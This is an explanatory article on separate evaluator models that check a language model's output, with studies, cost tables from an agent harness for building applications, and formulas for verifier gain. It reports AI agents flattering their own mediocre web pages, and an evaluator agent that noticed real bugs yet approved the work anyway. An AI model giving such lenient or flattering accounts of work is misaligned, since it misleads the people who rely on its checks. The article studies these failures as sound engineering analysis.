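# When a Separate Evaluator Model Improves a Language Model's Output

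## What a separate evaluator is and how it can change an output

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, such as an answer, a translation or a piece of code. It often gives different outputs for the same request, and any of them may be wrong. One common remedy is to have a second model check the output before anyone relies on it. The *generator* is the model that produces the output, or an agent built on that model. An agent is a program that lets the model use tools and work through many steps. The *evaluator* is a separate model call that judges the result. Researchers also call it a verifier, critic, grader, judge or reviewer, and use these terms mostly interchangeably.

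*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, a 2021 OpenAI paper by Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, includes a problem that two of their models got wrong. A kennel has three German Shepherds, which each eat 5 kilograms of food a day, and two bulldogs, which each eat 3. The task is to work out how much food the kennel needs for a week. The shepherds eat 15 kilograms a day and the bulldogs 6, so the answer is 7 × 21, or 147 kilograms. One model answered 56, having worked out a week's food for only one dog of each breed. The other answered 49.

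### What happens to the verdict

An evaluator's judgment changes the output only if the software around the two models acts on it. There are three usual ways to do this.

In *selection*, the generator solves the problem several times, say ten. The evaluator scores the solutions or compares them in pairs, and the software delivers the winner unchanged. Suppose seven attempts give 56 kilograms and three give 147. A majority vote would pick 56, but an evaluator that notices the missing dogs would pick 147. *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined ten attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at each of 434 banking, law and consulting tasks. Where the attempts disagreed about a figure or a conclusion, at least one was right 74% of the time, but the most frequent version was right only 47% of the time. Where all ten agreed, the shared value was wrong in 34% of cases, and selection can't correct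 those because none of the attempts contains the right answer.

A *gate* accepts or rejects a single output. The software releases accepted outputs. After a rejection, it either has the generator try again or stops and hands the matter to a person. Retrying in this way is called rejection sampling, and it needs a rule for when nothing passes. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, allowed ten attempts and kept the last one if none passed. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, went back to the unfiltered attempts. Both rules are sensible for an experiment, where every problem needs a score, but a kennel owner might prefer no answer to a rejected one.

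With a gate, the generator tries again without any information about why its last attempt failed. In *critique and revision*, the evaluator describes what is wrong ("this is the food for one dog of each breed"), and the generator receives that comment along with its old answer. This makes it possible to correct an error that every attempt shares.

Anthropic's *Evaluator optimizer* (2024), a short recipe with code, shows a minimal version of the loop. The generator writes a solution. The evaluator receives the task, the solution and a few criteria, with an instruction to judge the solution but not solve the task itself. It returns PASS, NEEDS_IMPROVEMENT or FAIL, with reasons. Unless the result is PASS, the generator tries again, using all its earlier attempts and the latest comments. The worked example asks for a stack that can report its smallest element without searching. The evaluator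 judged the first version's algorithm correct and efficient but withheld PASS over error handling and missing documentation, which the generator then added. Whether that was worth another round depends on what the user wanted the code for. The prompt also reserves PASS for work on which the evaluator has no further suggestions, and the code sets no limit on rounds, so the loop can spend many rounds on minor improvements. Anthropic's later guide, *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026), advises builders to set a maximum number of rounds and a quality threshold before they start.

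Zhang and colleagues tested a combination of these uses on five sets of office tasks. The same model generated ten attempts at each task and evaluated them. Selection alone raised the average score over a single attempt by 4.4 points with Gemini 3.5 Flash and by 4.1 points with Claude Opus 4.8. When the model also revised the selected attempt, the gains rose to 6.2 and 6.4 points. Rewriting alone does not seem to explain the difference, because when the model merged the ten attempts into a new document without checking any evidence, it scored below the full procedure on every set of tasks.

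They illustrate the procedure with a request for a company's 2025 revenue. Two attempts give 100 million, taken from a draft report, and a third gives 120 million, taken from the final report. All three label the figure in dollars, but it should be in euros. The evaluator can establish that the final report replaces the draft and select the third attempt, but only a revision can correct the currency. However, a mistaken comment during revision can lead the generator to abandon a correct answer. Selection and gates avoid this risk because they don't change the text.

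### Who or what does the checking

People say "the model checks its work" about very different arrangements. Much depends on the *context*, the text a model can read as it writes: the instructions, the conversation so far and its own earlier working.

*Self-evaluation* happens inside the generator's own context. The user asks in the same conversation whether 56 is right, and the working that led to 56 is still there. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compared how models handle an error in their own output with how they handle the same error when it comes from outside. Models often left their own errors uncorrected, a blind spot that averaged 64.5% and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. On one set of mathematics problems, they also used far more of the words that usually open a correction when the error came from outside. An engineer at Anthropic saw similar leniency in web design, where agents confidently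 praised their own mediocre pages. A separate judging agent was still lenient, but the engineer found it much easier to make that agent sceptical than to make the generator sceptical.

The *same model in a fresh context* sees the finished work without the history. Teaching slides from UT Austin show how a programmer can arrange this: save the code change to a file, open a new session and request a review of that file. The new session is no cleverer than the old one, but it has no earlier approval to defend. Zhang and colleagues suggest further reasons why a model might catch its own errors this way. Several attempts side by side expose a specific discrepancy, which no single attempt would have met. The evaluator can spend its whole effort on one doubtful claim, look up the source for it, and draw on written checks from past failures. (Lu and colleagues use "self-verification" for a model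 that judges its own answers in a new call. By the definitions here that is a fresh context, and the name invites confusion.)

A *different model* has different training and may miss different errors. It may also be better or worse at the task, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of using a different model. Lu and colleagues therefore distinguish between evaluators in the generator's own *model family*, one developer's line of related models in several sizes, and evaluators in other families.

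*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared the three arrangements on 30 Korean-language programs, tutorials and presentation scripts containing 150 planted errors. It scored reviewers by F1, which combines the share of planted errors a reviewer found with the share of its findings that matched a planted error. Review in the original session scored 27.1%, review by the same model in a new session scored 28.6%, and review by different models scored between 24.0% and 32.3%. The new session's lead over the original session was not statistically significant, and neither was the best different model's lead over the new session.

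That result seems to conflict with the large blind spot in *Self-Correction Bench*, but Song's test is not conclusive. The fresh-session reviewers did not see the original request, so the test cannot isolate the effect of the fresh session, and an unaudited keyword-based program matched the findings to the planted errors. The limited overlap between reviewers is more suggestive. In one run of each, a fresh session of the generator's model and GPT-5.4, a model from another developer, together found 85 planted errors, but only 35 of them appeared in both reviews.

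An *executable check* is ordinary software, such as a test suite that runs a program on known inputs or a proof checker that goes through each step of a proof. It applies a fixed rule, so it has no bias toward leniency. Anthropic's 2026 guide recommends such tools over an evaluator where they exist, but they can miss errors outside what they test. Cobbe and colleagues had given their models a calculator, and the solution that ends in 56 contains no arithmetic error, since 5 × 7 is 35, 3 × 7 is 21, and they add up to 56. The model had misread the question, and a check on the sums would let the answer through. The problem is larger for a business report, where somebody has to trace claims to sources and interpret requirements that lie in several files, and no single test covers all that. An evaluator can, however, run executable checks itself, and the one that Zhang and colleagues built does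 so.

### Four outcomes and three rates

However the checking works, an accept-or-reject verdict on an output that is either right or wrong can turn out in four ways.

| | The answer is correct (147 kg) | The answer is wrong (56 kg) |
|---|---|---|
| **The evaluator accepts it** | True positive: a correct order goes out | False positive: a wrong order goes out with approval |
| **The evaluator rejects it** | False negative: the system discards or reworks a good answer | True negative: the evaluator catches the error |

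Three rates describe how often each of these happens. The *pass rate* is the probability that one unaided attempt by the generator is correct. Zhou and colleagues estimated it by collecting 64 solutions to every problem and counting the correct ones. The *true positive rate* is the probability that the evaluator accepts a correct output. The *error detection rate*, which most papers call the true negative rate, is the probability that it rejects an incorrect output.

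Suppose the generator attempts the kennel problem 100 times and gets it right 60 times, a pass rate of 60%. If the evaluator accepts 54 of the 60 correct solutions, its true positive rate is 90%. If it rejects 30 of the 40 wrong ones and accepts the other ten, its error detection rate is 75%.

Describing an evaluator's accuracy requires both its true positive rate and its true negative rate. An evaluator that accepts everything has a perfect true positive rate but catches no errors, and if 95% of the generator's outputs are correct, its verdicts will still be right 95% of the time. Both rates also depend on the generator and the tasks. Zhou and colleagues found that evaluators recognised correct solutions more reliably on easy problems, and that they missed more of the errors made by strong generators than of those made by weak ones. Rates measured with one generator and one set of tasks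 may not hold for another.

All of this assumes an agreed definition of "correct". Cobbe and colleagues counted a solution as correct if its final number was right. One sample solution in their paper reaches the right number through faulty reasoning, and their verifier gave it a low score. Under their definition that score is a false negative, though a teacher might agree with it.

### Where the idea came from

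Cobbe and colleagues built an early system for selecting among a language model's outputs. They credit a 2020 storytelling system that also generated several continuations and ranked them. They used GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school mathematics problems that take two to eight steps to solve. They first trained a generator briefly on the problems, then had it write 100 solutions to each training problem and labelled each solution correct or incorrect by its final answer. They used those labels to train a second model, the verifier, to estimate the probability that a solution was correct. For a new problem, the generator wrote 100 solutions and the system returned the one the verifier scored highest.

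With the full training set, a generator and a verifier of 6 billion parameters each (parameters are a model's adjustable numbers, a rough measure of its size) slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that answered alone. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that adding the verifier helped about as much as making the model thirty times larger. A large generator with a small verifier did significantly better than a small generator with a large verifier, and they suspected that the verifier was often relying on fairly coarse clues instead of checking the solution thoroughly. Generating more attempts improved results up to about 400 per problem. Beyond that, results got worse, probably because a longer search also produces more wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.

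Each of these verifiers was trained on labelled solutions to the kind of problem it would judge, whereas most evaluators in the later studies here are general-purpose models with a written prompt. The finding about sizes is therefore little more than a reason to try a small evaluator.

The looped version got its usual name in December 2024, when Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang described the *evaluator-optimizer* workflow in Anthropic's *Building effective agents*. One model call generates a response and another evaluates it and gives feedback, in a loop. One of their examples was literary translation, where a critic can point out nuances the translator may have missed on the first pass. They gave two signs that a task suits the workflow: the output demonstrably improves when a person explains what is wrong with it, and a model can give that kind of feedback. A builder can check for the first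 sign by hand in a few minutes, for example by telling the generator that there are three shepherds and seeing whether it then answers 147.

Both signs concern whether feedback works, but an evaluator's value also depends on how often the first attempt needs feedback. If the generator gets the dog food right every time, the evaluator has no errors to catch and may reject good answers by mistake. It also can't help by selecting among answers if the generator never gets one right. The engineer at Anthropic who watched agents praise their own pages concluded that an evaluator is worth its cost when the task is beyond what the current model does reliably alone.

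## A worked case: building applications with two successive models

That conclusion came from several months of trying to get Anthropic's Claude models to build complete applications with no human help. In *Harness design for long-running application development*, Rajasekaran (2026) describes the *harness* he used, the software around a model that gives it tools, instructions and a sequence of steps. He ran it first on Claude Opus 4.5 and then, in a simpler form, on its successor, Claude Opus 4.6. The account covers only a handful of runs, so it is closer to an engineer's notes than to a controlled experiment. But it gives costs and examples of what the evaluator caught, and it describes how badly the evaluator worked at first.

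### Grading a web page

Rajasekaran started with web design, where no automatic test can determine whether a page is good. He borrowed the arrangement from generative adversarial networks, an older technique that trains two neural networks against each other, one to produce images and the other to tell them from real ones. He had one agent build a page and another criticise it, without training either.

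Models answer inconsistently when asked whether a design is beautiful, so Rajasekaran wrote four criteria that were easier to apply. Design quality meant that colours, type, layout and images formed a coherent whole. Originality meant visible, deliberate choices, which ruled out unmodified stock components and purple gradients over white cards, a familiar sign of AI-generated design. Craft covered technical matters such as spacing and contrast. Functionality meant that a visitor could find the main actions and complete a task without guessing. Claude already did well on craft and functionality, so he gave design quality and originality more weight. He also gave the evaluator a few examples with detailed scores, to bring its judgments closer to his own and to stop them drifting between rounds.

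The evaluator used Playwright, a tool that lets software operate a web browser, to navigate the live site and take screenshots before scoring each criterion and writing a critique. The generator then refined its design or, if the scores weren't improving, started again with a different one. A run took 5 to 15 rounds and up to four hours.

Scores generally rose and then levelled off, but Rajasekaran regularly preferred a middle version to the last one, which is a good reason to keep them all. In one run, the generator built a website for a Dutch art museum. After nine rounds it had a polished, dark landing page, much as he expected. In the tenth it discarded that design and built a three-dimensional room with a chequered floor and paintings on the walls, with doorways leading from one gallery to the next. He had never seen a model make that kind of leap when it generated its output in a single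 attempt.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the evaluator. The generator also had the four criteria in its instructions, and its first pages, made before any feedback, were already noticeably better than pages made without them. The wording of the criteria also had side effects; the phrase "museum quality", for instance, pushed designs towards a similar look. Someone who has written good criteria can therefore try giving them to the generator alone before paying for a second model to apply them.

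### Three agents and an agreement

To build whole applications, Rajasekaran added a third agent, the planner, which turned a request of one to four sentences into a full product specification. He told it to be ambitious about what the product should do but to leave out detailed technical decisions, because a mistake in those would carry into everything built afterwards.

The generator then worked through the specification one feature at a time, in stages called sprints. At the end of each sprint, it reviewed its own work and handed it to the evaluator, which used the browser to click through the running application as a user would. The evaluator also tested the server behind the application and inspected its database.

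Since the specification was deliberately vague about details, the two agents had to agree on what "done" meant before each sprint. The generator proposed what it would build and how to verify it. The evaluator reviewed the proposal, and they exchanged files until they agreed. The generator wrote code only after that. The resulting "sprint contract" could be very detailed. The one for a level editor, which lets a user lay out the scenery of a video game, had 27 criteria.

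The evaluator tested the finished sprint against the contract and graded it on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. Each criterion had a minimum score, and if the work fell below any of them, the sprint failed and the generator received a detailed account of what was wrong. This process combined a gate with critique and revision. Because the minimums were separate, an attractive interface couldn't make up for a broken feature.

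Two of Rajasekaran's colleagues, Prabaker and Wilson (2026), later described the harness in a conference talk, *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*. They said the team tried giving the evaluator a record of how the generator had worked, but decided against it because the evaluator could adopt the generator's mistaken confidence. The evaluator was meant to report defects in the product and leave the generator to find the cause, but it often did more. In one published finding, it identified the faulty line of code and supplied the corrected condition.

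### A game maker that did not play

Rajasekaran reports that in the first full test, Opus 4.5 built a "2D retro game maker" once alone and once in the harness. The application was supposed to include a level editor, a sprite editor (sprites are the small images that represent characters and objects), character behaviours, and a mode for playing the result.

| | Opus 4.5 alone | Opus 4.5 in the full harness |
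|---|---|---|
| Time | 20 minutes | 6 hours |
| Cost | $9 | $200 |
| Starting point | The user's one-sentence request | A specification with 16 features, over ten sprints |
| Play mode | Characters appeared but did not respond | The player could move a character and play |

The cheap version looked plausible until someone tried to play a game. The characters, score and health display appeared on the screen, but the arrow keys and space bar did nothing. The code that defined the characters had no working connection to the code that ran the game, and nothing on the screen showed where the fault was.

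The game in the expensive version worked but had flaws. A character that jumped onto a platform ended up overlapping it, and one generated level contained a wall too high to jump. Users still had to discover for themselves that they needed to make sprites before filling a level.

The evaluator's logs record the kind of fault it caught. One tool was supposed to fill a rectangle with tiles but placed them only where the user started and finished dragging. The delete key didn't remove a selected object, because the code required two things to be selected and a click selected only one. A request to reorder the frames of an animation failed because the server interpreted the word "reorder" as a frame number. Prabaker and Wilson add that the unit tests, which check small pieces of a program separately, had missed this last fault. The evaluator found it by using the application.

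These findings are better evidence for the evaluator than the contrast between the two products is. The full harness also had a planner, sprints and contracts, and it cost about 22 times as much. Any of these differences could have helped, and the published comparison has no run with the planner but without the evaluator. For $200, Rajasekaran could have had Opus 4.5 make 22 attempts alone, and a person could have checked the arrow keys in each one within seconds. Prabaker and Wilson present the harness as an expensive experiment, not an efficient way to build an application.

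### An evaluator that excused what it found

Claude was not a good tester at first. In early runs, Rajasekaran watched it identify real problems, decide they weren't a big deal, and approve the work. It also tested superficially, so subtler bugs got through. These failures need different remedies. If an evaluator misses a broken delete key because it never tried it, it has to test more, but if it noticed the bug and still passed the work, it has to apply a stricter standard.

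He dealt with both by reading the evaluator's logs, looking for places where its judgment differed from his, and rewriting its instructions to cover them. It took several rounds before he found the grading reasonable. In the Frontier Systems interview *Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic*, he describes starting runs in the evening and reading the transcripts the next morning. He might find ten or twelve things to correct in a single transcript. At first he could see within minutes that a run was going wrong, but as the system improved, problems appeared later and he had to read further to find them. The $200 does not include any of this work.

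Even the tuned evaluator missed small layout problems, awkward interactions and bugs in features buried several levels deep. Rajasekaran didn't publish how many faults it missed or how much good work it rejected, so nobody can calculate its error detection rate or its true positive rate. His own judgment was the standard both for tuning the evaluator and for deciding whether the finished product was better.

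Some of the tuning may carry over to other projects. Prabaker and Wilson say they aimed to capture weaknesses that recur in the model's work, such as generic design, so that the instructions would not be specific to one application. However, all their examples are web applications, and they expect other fields to need their own examples of good and bad work.

### Taking the harness apart

Rajasekaran argues that every part of a harness rests on an assumption about something the model can't do alone, and that these assumptions go out of date as models improve. Anthropic had already seen this happen once. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to rush its work as it neared what it took to be the limit of its context, so an earlier harness periodically cleared the context and started a fresh agent with written notes. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) reports that the habit was gone in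 Opus 4.5, which made the resets pure overhead. (In the conference talk, Prabaker placed the change one model later, between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Even inside the company, people seem to have been working from impressions.)

Rajasekaran first tried to simplify the harness by cutting it back radically, but he couldn't match the original results or tell which of the missing parts had mattered. He then removed one part at a time. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 while he was doing this, and he could drop the sprints altogether because the new model could build coherently for more than two hours without having the work divided up. He kept the planner, because without one the generator started coding at once and produced an application with fewer features. He also kept the evaluator, but moved it to the end of the build.

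To test the simplified version, he asked for a browser-based digital audio workstation, a program for composing, recording and mixing music. The run took just under four hours.

| Phase | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 4.7 minutes | $0.46 |
| First build | 2 hours 7 minutes | $71.08 |
| First evaluation | 8.8 minutes | $3.24 |
| Second build | 1 hour 2 minutes | $36.89 |
| Second evaluation | 6.8 minutes | $3.09 |
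| Third build | 10.9 minutes | $5.88 |
| Third evaluation | 9.6 minutes | $4.06 |
| Total | 3 hours 50 minutes | $124.70 |

The first evaluation rated the design favorably but found that several central features were display-only. Users could not drag a clip of music along the timeline, the instruments had no control panels, and the sound effects had no graphical editors. The specification required all three. The second evaluation, after another hour of building, found that the record button switched on and off without capturing any sound, that users could not split clips or resize them by dragging an edge, and that the effects still had plain numeric sliders. The post does not list the findings of the third evaluation.

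The three evaluations together cost $10.39, about 8% of the total. The two further builds they prompted cost $42.77. Checking and repairs added $53.16 to the $71.54 spent on planning and the first build, an increase of 74%. If the evaluator had accepted the first build, the check would have cost $3.24. A budget for this kind of evaluator needs to allow mainly for the further builds it prompts.

It also had a limit that tuning would not remove, because Claude can't hear. It could set a tempo and add a drum track to confirm that the controls worked, but it couldn't tell whether the result was worth listening to. Prabaker and Wilson report that people who listened thought the application was well developed but the music was poor.

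### Did the boundary move?

Rajasekaran attributes the change between the two models to how much the generator could do reliably alone. The game maker and similar projects were right at the limit of what Opus 4.5 could do reliably without an evaluator, and the evaluator caught significant problems throughout the build. Opus 4.6 could do more alone, so many tasks that had needed a check no longer did, and for those the evaluator was unnecessary overhead. It still helped with the parts of a build that remained at the model's limit. On this view, whether to use an evaluator depends on both the task and the model.

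The music program supports the claim that an evaluator still helps on tasks near the limit of the model's abilities. Opus 4.6 wrote a large, coherent application, but its record button didn't work. The claim that the evaluator had become unnecessary on easier tasks is plausible, but the post gives no example of it. It describes no task that both models attempted, and no project that Opus 4.6 built both with and without the evaluator. The fall in cost from $200 to about $125 isn't evidence for the claim either, because a game maker and a music program take different amounts of work to build.

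Several other things changed along with the generator. The evaluator now saw the work only after a complete build, so it had fewer chances to object. If Opus 4.6 also took over as evaluator, the evaluator was probably better too, since Anthropic had advertised the new model as stronger at reviewing code. The same engineer designed the harness, tuned it and judged the results, knowing which version had produced each one. The evaluator's scores can't replace his judgment because, as Prabaker and Wilson say, they are not very comparable across products and runs.

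Their talk is the fullest later account of the harness, but it still concerns Opus 4.5 and 4.6. They also narrowed their claim, saying they thought the full harness suited mainly new projects unless a team was prepared to do a lot of testing and customisation. When someone asked about production use, Prabaker did not name any internal tool built entirely by the harness. Anthropic had used parts of it in other work, such as having one agent write a bug fix and another evaluate it.

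Anthropic has since moved to stronger models and kept recommending separate evaluators, but none of the later accounts describes building the game maker or the music program again. Martin (2026), in *Claude for long-horizon tasks*, used Outcomes, an Anthropic product that has a separate evaluator grade an agent's work, with Opus 4.7 and a more powerful model. The agents spent twenty rounds on a contest to train a small language model in under ten minutes. Martin reported strong results from the more powerful model but gave no scores in the talk and had no run without the evaluator for comparison.

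Anthropic has removed other parts of its harnesses besides the sprints. It deleted more than 80% of the standing instructions in Claude Code, its programming agent, for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (Anthropic, 2026) reports no measurable loss on the company's coding evaluations, and still suggests having separate agents check work against written criteria. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* also tells developers to reconsider which old instructions and safeguards they need, but it says separate evaluators with a fresh context tend to outperform self-critique. That advice compares two ways of checking Fable 5's work, and doesn't cover which tasks the model now does well enough to need neither.

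## Calculating what an evaluator can add

Simple arithmetic can show how an evaluator's value depends on what the generator does well alone. What an evaluator would add to a task can be roughly calculated from estimates of three rates: the generator's pass rate (p), the evaluator's true positive rate (T) and the evaluator's error detection rate (D). Rajasekaran's account doesn't include the numbers needed for this calculation.

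### The gain from accepting and rejecting

In the kennel example, the evaluator accepted 54 correct answers and ten wrong ones, so 84.4% of the 64 answers the software would release are correct. Without the evaluator, the figure was 60%. Lu and colleagues call the difference, here 24.4 percentage points, the *verifier gain*.

The same count works for any rates. Out of all outputs, the evaluator rightly accepts a share pT and wrongly accepts a share (1 − p)(1 − D). So:

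Share of accepted outputs that are correct = pT / (pT + (1 − p)(1 − D))

Subtracting p gives the gain:

Verifier gain = p(1 − p)(T + D − 1) / (pT + (1 − p)(1 − D))

The gain includes the factor p(1 − p), so it approaches zero as the pass rate p nears 0, where there are almost no correct outputs to accept, or 1, where there are almost no wrong ones to reject.

The factor T + D − 1 depends only on the evaluator's verdicts. An evaluator that tosses a coin accepts half the correct outputs and rejects half the wrong ones, so T + D is 1 and the gain is zero. If T + D is below 1, the evaluator is more likely to accept a wrong output than a correct one, and filtering makes the results worse. Zhou and colleagues found this on hard problems that required reasoning about short passages of text, where the average of T and D fell below one half and T + D was therefore below 1.

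Between the two extremes, the gain is largest at this pass rate:

p = 1 / (1 + √(T / (1 − D)))

The ratio T / (1 − D) compares how often the evaluator accepts a correct output with how often it accepts a wrong one. For the kennel evaluator the ratio is 0.9 / 0.25, or 3.6, and the gain peaks at 31 points when the generator's pass rate is about 35%. For any evaluator with a ratio above 1, the gain peaks at a pass rate below 50%, and a higher ratio moves the peak lower. Selection therefore adds most to a generator that fails more often than it succeeds, provided it sometimes succeeds.

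The same formula applies to medical screening, where the test acts as the evaluator and the share of people who have the disease replaces the pass rate. *Prevalence threshold (ϕe) and the geometry of screening curves* (Balayla, 2020) defines a threshold below which a positive result quickly becomes less trustworthy as the disease gets rarer. If T replaces the test's sensitivity and D its specificity, this threshold equals the pass rate at which verifier gain peaks.

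### Less room for improvement and harder errors

An evaluator may add less to a stronger generator because the generator makes fewer errors and those it does make may be harder to detect. The formula can separate these two effects.

| | p | T | D | Correct among accepted | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker generator | 50% | 90% | 68% | 73.8% | 23.8 points |
| Stronger generator | 90% | 97% | 17% | 91.3% | 1.3 points |
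| Fewer errors, no harder to detect | 90% | 97% | 68% | 96.5% | 6.5 points |
| Just as many errors, but harder to detect | 50% | 90% | 17% | 52.0% | 2.0 points |

Zhou and colleagues measured the two values of D when one model checked mathematics solutions from a weaker and a stronger generator. The pass rates and true positive rates are illustrative, so the gains calculated from them are too.

Either change alone would remove most of the original 23.8-point gain. Fewer errors would reduce it to 6.5 points, and errors that are harder to detect would reduce it to 2.0. No evaluator can add more than ten points to a generator that is right 90% of the time, but a better evaluator could still recover much of the gap between 1.3 and 6.5 points. A builder whose evaluator has stopped helping should therefore check the errors the evaluator misses before concluding that the generator no longer needs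 one.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, made the same distinction with a more general measure, the *generation-verification gap*. The gap is the generator's average score on a task after its outputs are reweighted to favor those a model judges better, minus its original average. If the verdict is accept or reject and an output scores 1 or 0, the gap on a single problem is the verifier gain. They mainly studied models that judge their own outputs. With very small models such as Qwen-1.5 0.5B, the gap was zero or negative under nearly every checking method they tried, even though the models solved some of the problems.

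They point out that a generator with 99% accuracy can have a gap of at most one point, and that its few errors are probably subtle. So they define a *relative gap*, which divides the improvement on each problem by the distance from a perfect score. If every problem had the pass rate in the table, the relative gap would be 48% for the weaker generator and 13% for the stronger one. If the stronger generator's errors were also as easy to detect as the weaker one's, its relative gap would be 65%. The decline in the relative gap therefore comes entirely from the stronger generator's errors being harder to detect.

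*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) uses the same name for nearly the opposite quantity. Its gap is the share of problems for which at least one attempt was correct, minus the share for which the evaluator picked a correct one. A large gap there means the evaluator often failed to pick a correct attempt when one was available, whereas in *Mind the Gap* a large gap is a good sign.

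### Does the formula predict real gains?

Lu and colleagues tested verifier gain with twelve models, the three smallest from each of four families. They paired each model as generator with every model as evaluator, including itself, which made 144 pairs. For each problem, the generator produced up to ten answers, stopping when the evaluator accepted one. They compared the actual improvement in accuracy with the gain they calculated from the rates, averaging each pair's results over their nine sets of tasks.

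The calculated gain predicted the actual gain, and the correlation was considerably stronger with ten attempts than with three. It should be, since the formula describes the result when a system can keep trying until an answer passes. A builder can estimate the rates in the formula from a single round of checking, without running the whole retry loop.

A correlation across pairs is mainly evidence that the formula ranks them in the right order. On a particular task, a predicted gain of six points may still turn out to be larger or smaller, for two common reasons.

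One is the limit on attempts. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for a system that makes N attempts at a problem, picks at random among those the evaluator accepts, and delivers nothing if it accepts none. Let s be the probability that the evaluator accepts any one attempt, which is the denominator in the formulas above. Then:

Probability of delivering a correct answer = (pT / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

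The first part is the share of accepted outputs that are correct, and the second is the probability that at least one attempt passes. For the weaker generator in the table, s is 61%. One attempt delivers a correct answer 45% of the time, which is worse than the generator's 50% without an evaluator. Three attempts raise this to 69%, but it can't exceed 73.8% however many attempts are allowed.

A real coding agent showed the same loss on 492 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real open-source software problems. The agent resolved 32.5% of the issues in one attempt. When an evaluator screened that attempt at a fixed threshold, the figure fell to 25.1%, because the evaluator rejected some correct fixes and there was no second attempt to fall back on. Iyengar's planning method, which sets the threshold from a small sample of labelled attempts, used no evaluator for one attempt, a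 lenient one for two and a stricter one for four or more. These results count an undelivered answer as a failure, so someone who would rather have no fix than a bad one may still want to use an evaluator on a single attempt.

The other reason is averaging. Suppose half of a system's tasks are so easy that the generator always gets them right, and half are so hard that it never does. The average pass rate is 50%, and with T at 90% and D at 68% the formula promises 23.8 points. But retrying gains nothing. The easy tasks were right already, and on the hard ones the generator just keeps going until the evaluator accepts a wrong answer. (If the software made one attempt and withheld whatever the evaluator rejected, 73.8% of the released answers really would be correct. That improvement comes from withholding more of the hard tasks, and none of them gets solved.)

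Real tasks often come close to this pattern. Iyengar examined attempts by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, at 128 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. Its average pass rate was 27%. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct answer for 96% of the problems. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128. It is safer to apply the formula to groups of similarly difficult tasks and average the results.

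T and D vary with difficulty too. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Iyengar predicted how much a system that chooses among 64 attempts would gain from judging each attempt by the majority of nine verdicts instead of by one. The predicted gain was 10.0 points using the evaluators' average rates and 4.6 using separate rates for each question. The actual gain was 4.8.

### Why more attempts stop helping

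If a correct answer turns up only once in a thousand attempts, a builder might make several thousand attempts. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) made up to 10,000 attempts per problem. They separated two requirements. *Coverage* is the share of problems for which at least one attempt is correct. *Precision*, as they use the word, is how well the system can then identify the correct attempts.

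With Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, rose from 82.9% at 100 attempts to 98.44% at 10,000. The methods tested for choosing among the attempts included majority voting and a reward model, which is a model trained to score outputs. Over the same range, the best improvement from any of these methods was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Majority voting can't find a correct answer that appears only a handful of times among thousands of others. The reward model could have found it in principle, and some of the correct attempts probably had sound reasoning for it to recognize, because over 90% of the correct solutions that were read by hand, on easier school problems, did.

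Where software could check the answers, more attempts led to more solved problems. On SWE-bench Lite, another set of real software issues, the share solved rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. However, the same tests identified successful attempts and determined the final score, so the results can't show whether any wrong solutions passed.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, looked for those solutions. They had models write short programs for two sets of tasks, accepted any program that passed the original tests, and then ran the accepted programs through a much larger set of hidden tests. In one task, the program had to return the positive numbers in a list. One accepted solution converted decimals to whole numbers. The original tests didn't catch this error because they contained only whole numbers.

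Retrying can't fix this, because every new attempt that passes has the same chance of being one of these false acceptances. However many attempts are allowed, accuracy can't exceed the share of accepted outputs that are correct. This limit was lower for weaker models. For several of them, it was below the accuracy that GPT-4o, a much stronger model at the time, reached in a single attempt, so even unlimited retries would not have closed the gap.

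Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of attempts was finite even when attempts were free. They gave a correct program a value of 1, no program a value of 0, and an accepted wrong program a penalty. With a penalty of 4, none of the four models they plotted was worth running more than five times per task. The models solved easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts went mostly to hard tasks, where an accepted program was more likely to be wrong. With a high enough penalty, the best number of attempts was zero, which follows from the formula. If a wrong output does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, releasing accepted outputs is worthwhile only if more than 80% of them are correct. The weaker generator in the table falls below that threshold, at 73.8%.

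Iyengar repeated part of this work on the same kind of programming task and found that the original tests passed 31% of the wrong programs by GPT-4o, but only 1.5% of those by a weaker model, Vicuna-7B. Stroebl and colleagues found that a stronger model's accepted programs are nevertheless more often correct. Both can be true because the stronger model makes so few errors. Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, and the tests pass every correct program. Then, with those error pass rates, about 12% of the weak model's accepted programs are wrong, against 3% of the strong model's.

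Later work has mostly tried to raise the ceiling by improving the evaluator. Since the ceiling depends on the evaluator only through the ratio T / (1 − D), a change that raises the acceptance rates of correct and wrong outputs by the same proportion doesn't help. Taking the majority verdict of several evaluators can fail in this way. Iyengar drew repeated verdicts from a pool of eight evaluator models on 500 MATH problems. Going from one verdict to the majority of nine raised the acceptance rate from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct answers and from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong ones. The ratio got slightly worse and the final results barely moved. For a third of the wrong answers, at least six of the eight evaluators accepted the answer, so more votes only confirmed the mistake. On GPQA, where the evaluators agreed less about wrong answers, the majority accepted a quarter fewer of them and the results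 improved.

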